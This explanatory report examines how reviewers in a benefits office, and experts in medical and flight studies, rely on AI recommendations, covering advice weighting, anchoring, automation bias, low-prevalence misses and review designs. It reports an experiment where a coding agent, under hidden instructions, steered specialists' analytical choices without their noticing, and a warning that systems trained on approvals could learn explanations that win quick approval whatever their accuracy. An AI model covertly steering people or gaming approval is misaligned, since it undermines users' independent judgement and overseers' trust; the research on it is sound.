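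The larger difficulty for the benefits office is that it has no initial estimates, so it doesn't know what a reviewer would have chosen alone. If the reviewer who settled on 120 euros would have chosen 95 alone, the AI's suggestion of 140 had a weight of (120 − 95) ÷ (140 − 95), or about 0.56. Judge-first review, in which reviewers record a judgement before seeing the AI's, would provide these estimates.

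The office could also borrow the design of the wheel experiment. Suppose it invents a claim with a correct amount of 95 euros and shows some reviewers, chosen at random, a recommendation of 140 euros and the rest a recommendation of 60. If the first group settles on an average of 115 euros and the second on 83, the difference between the groups is 32 euros, or 40% of the 80-euro difference between the recommendations. With ten reviewers and one claim, this result could easily be due to chance, so the office would have to repeat the test with several claims before relying on the figure.

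### How much weight the advice deserves

For some tasks, there is a formula for the right weight. Suppose the reviewer and the AI each estimate the average weekly income of a self-employed claimant. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, so a large error by one is no more likely when the other also errs. Let σ_h be the spread (standard deviation) of the human's errors and σ_a the spread of the AI's. If the final estimate gives the AI a weight of w, the variance of its error is

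(1−w)²·σ_h² + w²·σ_a²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

best weight = σ_h² ÷ (σ_h² + σ_a²)

If the reviewer and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight to give the AI's suggestion is 0.5. If the reviewer's errors have a spread of 20 euros and the AI's have a spread of 10, the best weight is 20² ÷ (20² + 10²), or 0.8. If the two spreads are swapped, it is 0.2. The table gives the spread of errors in the final estimate for different weights.

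| Weight given to the AI | Reviewer's spread 20, AI's 10 | Reviewer's spread 10, AI's 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 16.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| 1 (adopt it) | 10.0 | 20.0 |

When the AI's advice gets the best weight, the final estimate is better than the reviewer's or the AI's alone, even if one is much worse than the other, so moving towards good advice is not a bias. But if the best weight for the AI is 0.2 and the reviewer moves halfway towards its advice, the final estimate has a larger error (11.2) than the reviewer's estimate without the advice (10.0).

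Under these assumptions, advice makes the reviewer less accurate on average only if the reviewer gives it more than twice the best weight. If the AI is at least as accurate as the reviewer, the best weight is at least 0.5, so no weight up to 1 makes the reviewer less accurate on average. This helps explain how people can rely heavily on an AI's answers and still become more accurate overall.

The assumption of independence often fails, for example when the reviewer and the AI rely on the same misprinted payslip. In the first column of the table, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the best weight on the AI's suggestion from 0.8 to 1, so including the reviewer's own estimate does not improve the result. In the second column, the same correlation lowers the weight from 0.2 to 0, so the reviewer should ignore the AI.

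Averaging also fails when the rules fix the amount. If the AI recommends 140 euros and the right answer is 95, every figure between them is wrong. The best weight is then 1 for the 950 correct recommendations and 0 for the 50 wrong ones, an average of 0.95. A reviewer who accepted everything would average 1, close to this ideal, but would catch no errors. For this kind of work, the office needs to know whether reviewers give the AI less weight when it is wrong.

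### Whether following AI advice is anchoring

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues proposed that anchoring on an AI's prediction stops people from considering alternatives, which helps explain why people using AI often do worse than the AI alone. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025), Collins argues that their experiments don't show a bias.

Rastogi and colleagues showed online workers an AI's predictions of whether students would pass a class and asked them to make their own. They told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time and chose 15 practice examples to match. The AI's real accuracy on the test set was 66.5%. The researchers reversed eight of the 36 predictions shown to workers, which lowered the accuracy to 58%. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. Those with 25 seconds disagreed with the reversed predictions more often,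 which the researchers took as a sign of weaker anchoring.

Collins points out that this result is barely significant and that the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Workers may also be following the AI until they find a clear reason not to, rather than adjusting from an anchor, and more time makes such a reason easier to find.

In the second experiment, the AI lacked three facts that the workers could see, including how many hours the student studied. It was about 60% accurate, but the researchers again told workers it was 85% accurate. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its predictions were less accurate than people working without it, and Rastogi and colleagues attributed this harm to anchoring.

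Collins replies that the only way to avoid this harm is to ignore the AI completely. The formula for the best weight supports his claim. If a reviewer's own estimate is exactly right, moving it towards a different AI figure makes it worse, even when the reviewer gives the AI the weight that works best over many cases. Lower accuracy when the AI is wrong is therefore not evidence that reviewers give it too much weight. Collins also notes that when the AI was right, workers with AI did much better in the experiment than workers alone.

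The workers' trust was also reasonable given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a worker alone is right 60% of the time and the AI 85%, with independent errors. The AI is right and the worker wrong in 34% of cases (0.85 × 0.40), and the worker is right and the AI wrong in 9% (0.15 × 0.60). The AI is right in about 79% of their disagreements, so the worker should usually give way. At the AI's real accuracy of 60%, each would be right in half of their disagreements. The workers gave the AI too much weight because they had false information about it, which is a different fault from failing to adjust.

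Rastogi and colleagues also tried giving people more time when the AI was unsure. Collins observes that whatever made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so accuracy hardly changed. In signal detection terms, the workers' criterion shifted without a change in their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

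Collins argues that people usually anchor too weakly on a model's output. He reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment in which people could use a statistical model's forecasts and alter them within limits. Those who could change each forecast by a small amount did about as well as the unaltered model, while those who could change ten forecasts made them worse. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues also gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

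Moving towards an AI's answer is therefore not always a mistake. But reviewers are there to catch the AI's errors, and they can give those errors too much weight even when they give the AI's answers too little weight on average. The workers in the second experiment had facts that the AI lacked and should have given its answers less weight when those facts mattered, but they did no better than the AI alone.

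The AI's figure can also affect how a reviewer reads the file, which would be a bias even if the AI were excellent. Suppose the best weight for the AI's figure is 0.5, and the file alone would have led the reviewer to 95 euros. Having seen the AI's 140, the reviewer reads the evidence more generously and forms their own estimate of 117.50. They then move halfway to the AI's figure, to about 129. Each step seems moderate, but the AI's figure has received a weight of 0.75 because the reviewer counted it twice.

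### Experiments with pathologists and radiologists

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. These came from a real AI model, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

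When the experts used the AI, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 under it. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's figure still influenced the experts when it was less accurate than they were, but less strongly.

Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with its help, experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all estimates, even though the AI made the experts more accurate on average.

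Some of the estimates counted in the 7% would have crossed the 25% line on a second look even without the AI, because estimates of this kind vary a lot. The experts didn't do a second round without the AI, so we don't know how many. The 7% is also a share of all estimates, so it depends on how often the AI was wrong. In a benefits office where 50 in 1,000 AI recommendations are wrong, at most 5% of decisions could go wrong this way, even if reviewers followed every error.

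Time pressure raised the weight experts gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as stronger anchoring, but it may have been sensible, because hurrying made the experts' own estimates about 13% less accurate and didn't affect the AI. Nobody knows whether 0.41 was the right weight without a time limit, but if it was, the formula gives a right weight of about 0.47 with one, close to the observed 0.48.

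Experts abandoned a correct answer in about 7% of their estimates, with or without time pressure. The average error in these cases was 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but each condition had only 19 such cases, so the difference may be due to chance.

Experts with more years of practice relied on the AI somewhat less. As a group, the experts felt more confident with the AI than without it, and their final answers tended to be closest to the AI's figure on the images where they felt surest.

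An earlier experiment shows a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

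These percentages are shares of the cases with wrong suggestions, so they aren't directly comparable with the pathologists' 7%. The fall also reflects both correct suggestions helping the radiologists and wrong ones misleading them. The run of ten correct suggestions gave them a reason to trust the system, much like the practice examples in the study by Rastogi and colleagues. But the radiologists had the images in front of them, and even the most experienced group answered more than half of the cases wrongly when the suggestion was wrong.

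Some tools can make the most skilled reviewers perform worse. Requarth cites a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the software.

### Approval and disapproval without a number

An AI can influence someone without giving an estimate. Researchers who summarise the evidence on a question first screen hundreds of abstracts to decide which papers are relevant. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports experiments on this task with 977 people, including Western graduate students, Asian bachelor's-degree holders and Western professionals. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input. Every participant also saw some abstracts with the name of a prestigious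 journal, some with a less prestigious one and some with none.

The AI's appraisals strongly and consistently shifted decisions in all three groups. Journal names had a much smaller effect, mainly making people more likely to include irrelevant abstracts from prestigious journals.

Participants were randomly assigned to see praise or disapproval, so the appraisals gave no information about which abstracts were relevant. The experiment is therefore closer to the wheel than the medical studies are. But the participants presumably didn't know about the random assignment and could reasonably have expected an AI's opinion to be informative, so Collins's objection still applies to any claim that they behaved irrationally. Even so, their decisions depended on something unrelated to the abstracts, which matters to anyone who relies on the resulting summary.

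### An agent with randomly assigned preferences

Many expert decisions have no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) questions the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. In the full study, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what.

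In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), each specialist spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, estimating how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They then recommended extending or ending the programme. There were five decisions along the way, and the paper sets out two defensible options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
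|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only enrolled farms |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the programme | End it |

For every participant and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the study, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side but to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

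On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have chosen it 50% of the time, as with a coin flip. One interpretation is that the agent determined 72% of the decisions, and that participants made the other 28% independently and agreed with it half the time by chance. The agent's preference also raised by 53 percentage points the chance that participants would abandon a side they had already taken.

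The direct effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. The agent's preference for extending or ending the programme shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), so the experiment doesn't firmly establish any effect. It also doesn't firmly establish that the agent could get people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, an effect of 23 points (p = 0.110).

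However, the agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the analytical decisions. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, the agent's preferences on those decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst who accepts the agent's choice of measure, farms and weights gets a result that favours one recommendation and then makes that recommendation, so the agent has little need to argue for it. This explanation fits the numbers, but another experiment is needed to confirm it.

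The study has other limits. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The sample was small, at fifty people, the cooperative was fictional, and the recommendation would not affect anyone. A real agent may also argue less firmly than one told to make the best honest case for a side.

Following the agent was not a mistake in this study, because both options were defensible and a busy analyst had little reason to resist a competent argument for one of them. The experiment also can't distinguish anchoring on a first suggestion from being persuaded by good reasons. The worry is that if many analysts used the same agent, and it had a consistent preference, it would push them all the same way and their agreement would look like independent support. That didn't happen in the study because coin flips sent different people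 in different directions.

### How written arguments steer a reviewer

When Herdağdelen and colleagues questioned participants after the task, most of what the participants remembered about their decisions was correct, and over half felt the recommendation was mainly their own. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

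A written explanation can steer people in ways that a number can't, because it also affects which question they try to answer. Suppose the AI recommends refusing a claim and could give either of two true explanations: "The claimant did not report 300 euros of income in March" or "The March payslip includes 300 euros of back pay". After reading the first, a reviewer is likely to look into whether the claimant was honest. The second is more likely to lead them to check how the rules treat back pay, which decides the claim.

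The first reviewer might still override the refusal, perhaps because the claimant seems to have made an innocent mistake. The log would then record an override, which would look like independent judgement. But the reviewer may still have deducted the 300 euros, because nothing in the explanation prompted them to check whether that income counted.

Requarth makes the same point about scientists who ask an AI for comments on a grant proposal. An expert can recognise and reject a bad suggestion, but will find it harder to notice that the comments have changed which problems seem important. A scientist could reject every suggestion and still end up working on different questions from those they started with.

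Some experimental evidence suggests that text can influence people without their noticing. In a 2026 study that Requarth describes, people wrote essays on contentious subjects such as the death penalty while an AI offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their attitudes shifted toward the suggestions. Most didn't notice, and described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced. Warning them beforehand or telling them about the bias afterwards made no difference.

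Knowing more about AI may not help either. Requarth cites an experiment in which people used ChatGPT to answer law school admission test questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. Neither experiment involved professional reviewers, and forming an opinion about the death penalty is very different from checking the amount on a benefit claim. Still, an office that relies on a warning in the training manual has little evidence that the warning works.

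The benefits office should also not assume that a detailed written reason for accepting a refusal shows that the reviewer reached that conclusion independently. If reviewers must explain each decision, many will probably reuse the AI's explanation, and some will sincerely believe it was their own. Reasons that mention something absent from the AI's explanation, such as a phone call or another payslip, are better evidence of independent judgement.

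The office can test for framing much as it would for anchoring on a number. It would prepare an invented claim with a wrong recommendation to refuse, write two truthful explanations that emphasise different facts, and show each reviewer one of the two, chosen at random. If 70% of reviewers overturn the refusal with one explanation and 40% with the other, the wording has changed the result for three claimants in ten. Reviewers would be unlikely to notice this by examining their own reasoning, because each sees only one version.

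## Why reviewers stop checking

Anchoring affects reviewers who read the file. Many errors get through simply because the reviewer never opens the payslips, or opens them but is thinking about something else. This happens even to reviewers who know how to check and know that the system makes mistakes.

### An experiment with an unreliable aid

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid sometimes failed, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce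 an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid noticed almost all of the six unannounced events, so these weren't hard to see. Those with the aid missed about 40% of the events (errors of omission). They also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions (errors of commission), although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions.

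The aid still improved performance overall. But students who had it averaged 88.7 events right, and they would have got 88 by following it every time without looking at a gauge, so their own monitoring added almost nothing.

Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain this. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students guessed only about 81%, which shows that people can doubt a system and still fail to check it. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors, and those who thought it failed more often made fewer. These are correlations among 39 people who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, so they don't show what caused the errors.

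### Long runs of correct output

Reviewers learn how reliable an AI system is from the errors they notice. Suppose a reviewer in a benefits office handles 100 claims a week, and the AI's recommendation is wrong on five of them. If she catches 60% of the errors, she sees three a week. If her attention slips and she catches only 20%, she sees one, and the system seems to have improved. If she stops opening the files, she sees no errors, so nothing prompts her to start again.

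Checking also catches fewer errors per hour as the AI gets better. Suppose a proper check takes 12 minutes and finds 60% of errors. If the AI's error rate is 5%, an office that checks 1,000 claims a week spends 200 hours and catches 30 errors, or almost 7 hours for each one. If the error rate falls to 1%, each error caught takes about 33 hours, and a reviewer with 100 claims a week will see no wrong recommendations in more than a third of weeks. It may then be reasonable to check less, but the office should make that decision, and in practice each reviewer makes it alone.

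People monitor an automatic system less closely when its reliability is constant than when it varies. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* discusses a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people carried out several flight tasks while an automatic system dealt with engine faults and sometimes missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between higher and lower for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were detecting far fewer of the system's failures than the others were.

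Seeding the caseload with deliberate errors can keep reviewers checking, much as an erratic AI would, because reviewers still see errors when the AI makes few of its own.

### Competing tasks

In the same 1993 research, people who only had to monitor the system detected its failures very well, whether or not its reliability varied. They stopped noticing failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel. People probably neglect the automated task because it seems to need their attention least.

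Organisations often buy an AI system to save time, then fill that time with other work. A benefits reviewer may have to answer the phone and deal with appeals between claims. Skitka's results also suggest that an aid may not free up much attention. Students who had one didn't follow the moving target any better than students without one, and they found the experiment just as difficult.

Removing all the other work might not help either. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of them, so someone with too little to do also performs badly. The theory doesn't specify how many claims a day is too few, but it suggests that a job made up entirely of approvals is unlikely to keep someone alert.

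### Rare errors

People searching for something miss a larger share of it when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the share of targets people missed rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else.

Professionals show the effect too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news article, reports on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which readers missed 30% of the cancers in a clinical setting, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also describes the effect in airport screeners and in drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

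Caruso and colleagues describe an explanation with two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before deciding that something is a target, and how long they are willing to search before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence, but their sensitivity stays much the same.

A higher criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. In the earlier example, Maria caught fewer errors with a stricter criterion but made fewer wrong decisions overall. Raising it does harm when a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening. Giving up the search early is harder to defend in a claims office, where the missing evidence may be on the next page.

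Some kinds of error can also be much rarer than an overall error rate of 5% suggests. If the AI overlooks a particular disability supplement in one claim in 2,000, a reviewer who handles 100 claims a week will get such a claim about every 20 weeks. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of search trials and found that people are especially likely to miss extremely rare items. In their medical example, about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show one specific sign of it.

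Feedback can make the effect stronger. People who hear after each case whether they were right soon learn that "nothing wrong here" is almost always the correct answer. Caruso and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which the effect appeared only when participants got feedback. They also cite research that found the same for novices and experts identifying abnormal blood cells. In a mammography task, feedback that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed made them too ready to report one.

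This complicates the advice to give benefits reviewers the results of blind second reviews. A random sample of Maria's accepted claims would be about 98% correct, and hearing that every week could teach her that checking is rarely worth the trouble. The office could also show her errors she and her colleagues missed, as long as it explained that it had picked these cases and that they weren't typical.

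The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Detection improved only when they inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but this also produced more false alarms.

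### Drifting attention

Bainbridge cited research showing that people can't effectively monitor an uneventful display for much more than half an hour. A recent experiment suggests that rare targets and declining attention may be largely the same problem. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of screens for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked participants whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else.

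People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The effect occurred even though participants got no feedback, which is hard to reconcile with experiments in which it depended on feedback. Mind wandering was self-reported and not experimentally manipulated, so it may not have caused the misses. Searching for a T a thousand times is also duller than reading claims, so reviewers' minds may wander less. If the explanation is right, telling distracted reviewers to be more suspicious won't help much, but shorter sessions or a change of task might.

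Mind wandering also made people slower on screens without a target. Checking for reviewers who approve claims too quickly will therefore miss some who have stopped paying attention, because they may spend a normal amount of time on a file without taking it in.

### When disagreeing takes more work

A reviewer can accept a recommendation with one click, but overriding it may mean working out the right amount, writing a reason and perhaps explaining it to a manager. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this extra work with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to mark a figure above each table as correct or incorrect. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures from the tables, but the researchers had prepared them themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

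Half of the workers, chosen at random, also had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. They flagged fewer figures and missed more errors than the other half. In the published version of the study, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) present this as one way that review design can make reviews worse.

But the workers who had to enter a correction also flagged fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for workers' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to flag figures without making them less accurate overall.

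In the benefits office, the same reluctance could reduce the number of wrong decisions and still not be worthwhile. Suppose a new form for overrides lowers Maria's detection rate from 60% to 50% and her wrong-override rate from 2% to 1%. Over 1,000 claims, she now misses 25 errors instead of 20 but overturns only about 10 correct recommendations instead of 19. The total falls from 39 wrong decisions to about 35, but five more claimants are left with an AI error that Maria would have caught without the form.

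Beck and colleagues suggest dividing the work, so that some people flag values they think are wrong and others correct them. Flagging a value then takes no more effort than accepting it. The benefits office could do this for complicated calculations, although the second person would also have to read the file.

### Bonuses, first impressions and attitudes to AI

The same experiment tested whether money would make people check more carefully. Half of the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or the workers may already have been doing their best. The result doesn't show that office reviewers would ignore a target that affects their careers.

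The AI's early accuracy made little difference either. Its first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but both groups treated the remaining seven in much the same way. Three tables may be too few to make anyone complacent. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and a benefits reviewer may see dozens of correct ones in a row.

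Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their results better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of them answered a survey about AI and automation. The half with less favourable views were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also flagged more correct figures.

The experiment doesn't show whether the benefits office should recruit sceptics as reviewers, because its test favoured suspicion. The researchers measured accuracy on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures, so a worker who flagged everything would have scored 57% and one who accepted everything only 43%. In the benefits office, 95% of recommendations are correct, so flagging everything would be wrong 95% of the time, and even a slight tendency to object too often could add more errors than it removes. Sceptical reviewers might still be better there.

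### Counting on someone else

Adding a second reviewer may not help. In another of Skitka's experiments with the flight simulator, 96 students working in pairs did no better than 48 working alone. In each pair, one person flew while the other helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems to represent a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

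Social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone, may be one reason reviewers stop checking. Skitka cites an earlier study in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching for brief flashes on a screen. The result of her own experiment isn't clear evidence of loafing, because the multiplication problems may also have distracted the second person.

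Adding a second reviewer can bring little benefit if each reviewer puts in less effort because they rely on the other. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. If each catches only 40% because they rely on the other, together they catch 64%, barely more than one careful reviewer. In practice, both totals would usually be lower because some errors are hard for everyone to catch.

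A benefits reviewer can rely on many people besides a partner to catch errors. The claimant can appeal, auditors will look at a sample, and the supplier presumably tested the system. Each may assume the reviewer has read the file.

### Experience and training

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone didn't overcome complacency, and they concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. An office therefore can't assume that its most senior staff are still checking.

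Skitka's experiment with pairs gives a slightly more hopeful result, because it also compared three kinds of training.

| What participants learned | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid against the instruments | 3.31 |
| People tend to make errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

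Telling people that they must check, or adding the word "Verify" to every message from the aid, made no reliable difference. Training that explained the errors helped, but participants who had it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed.

An omission by the AI gives the reviewer nothing to question, unlike a wrong instruction. Training may therefore help a benefits reviewer challenge a doubtful refusal but do little for a claimant entitled to a supplement the AI never mentioned. A short list of entitlements to look for in every file would give the reviewer a prompt that doesn't depend on the AI, although reviewers can also tick items off without checking.

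### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who can't interpret a payslip has little reason to open it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an AI system gradually weakens the skills that oversight requires. People who approve finished work have fewer chances to look for evidence, consider other explanations and build their own knowledge. Newcomers may never acquire those skills.

Some of the evidence behind this argument is weak. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people who wrote essays with the help of a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. That may only mean that they were doing less of the work at the time. To show a loss of skill, researchers have to test people without the AI.

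A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked at colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. Doctors still did some examinations without the AI. The researchers compared 1,443 unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, so the fall wasn't due to beginners failing to learn.

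The study didn't randomly assign patients or doctors, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations per doctor. The doctors may also have kept their skill but become less attentive without the AI to prompt them. A loss of either skill or attention would worry a benefits office, which needs reviewers who can find errors the AI doesn't point out.

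Poor checking can also affect the AI. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success and use them to train their systems. If the benefits office's supplier did this, each wrong refusal that a tired reviewer accepted would become an example of a good decision. The system might also learn to write explanations that people approve quickly, whether or not the explanations are right.

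Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. If each of the office's ten reviewers decided 5 of their 100 weekly claims from scratch, the office would have 50 unaided decisions a week. These would keep the reviewers in practice and show over several months whether their unaided accuracy was falling. The office would lose some of the time the AI saves, and it would have to check the unaided decisions, since nobody knows in advance which are right.

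### From gauges to written text

Much of this evidence comes from people watching instruments or searching images, but some of it probably applies to a claims office, where reviewers also have competing tasks and can hand over responsibility to a machine. If students won't glance at a gauge on the same screen, a busy official seems unlikely to always spend ten minutes on a file.

The time pressure is different, however. In the flight simulator, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not anyone had noticed it, but a claim stays in the queue until someone decides it. A tired reviewer can take a break without missing anything, unless the office sets a daily quota that leaves no time for breaks.

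Checking a text also takes knowledge of the subject. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. On one table, the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of workers did. Looking harder would probably not have helped them there. A benefits reviewer who misses an error about back pay may likewise have read the payslip carefully but not known the rule.

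People in the search experiments also know what they are looking for, such as a letter T or a gun. An AI's written assessment of a claim can be wrong in many ways, including by leaving something out. The low-prevalence effect might be stronger when people don't know what the rare error will look like, but experiments with letters and X-rays can't establish that.

Written output also gives reviewers more ways to feel they have checked it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced programmers assumed that an AI agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In the benefits office, a reviewer might read the AI's explanation closely, confirm that it cites the right regulation, and approve the refusal without opening the payslip.

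## Review procedures that try to keep judgement independent

Telling reviewers to check more carefully has had limited success, so researchers have also tried changing the review procedure. A benefits office could hide the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has decided, show the evidence behind the recommendation, or have two people decide separately. Most of the trials come from medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that the evidence in that field was mostly about diagnosis, with less on administrative work.

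### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In judge-first review, the reviewer reads the file and records a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, then keeps or changes that decision. The recommendation therefore can't anchor the reviewer's first reading of the file. The procedure also makes it harder to skip the file, because the reviewer has no answer to copy.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing" because they are meant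 to make people think before accepting an answer.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | No suggestion |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong suggestions. It didn't noticeably improve overall accuracy, so people probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts their accuracy on those questions at 67%, against 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, and participants found them more complex to use.

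In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested judge-first review with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. Almost all of this difference came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

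For findings on which experts usually agree, the judge-first group was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, against 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, the judge-first group was right 94% of the time, against 96%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they held in the benefits office, judge-first review would prevent 2 wrong decisions among the 50 wrong recommendations but add 19 among the 950 correct ones. It would reduce wrong decisions overall only if the AI were wrong in more than a third of cases. At the office's 5% error rate, it would be worthwhile only if missing an error were about ten times as bad as overturning a correct recommendation.

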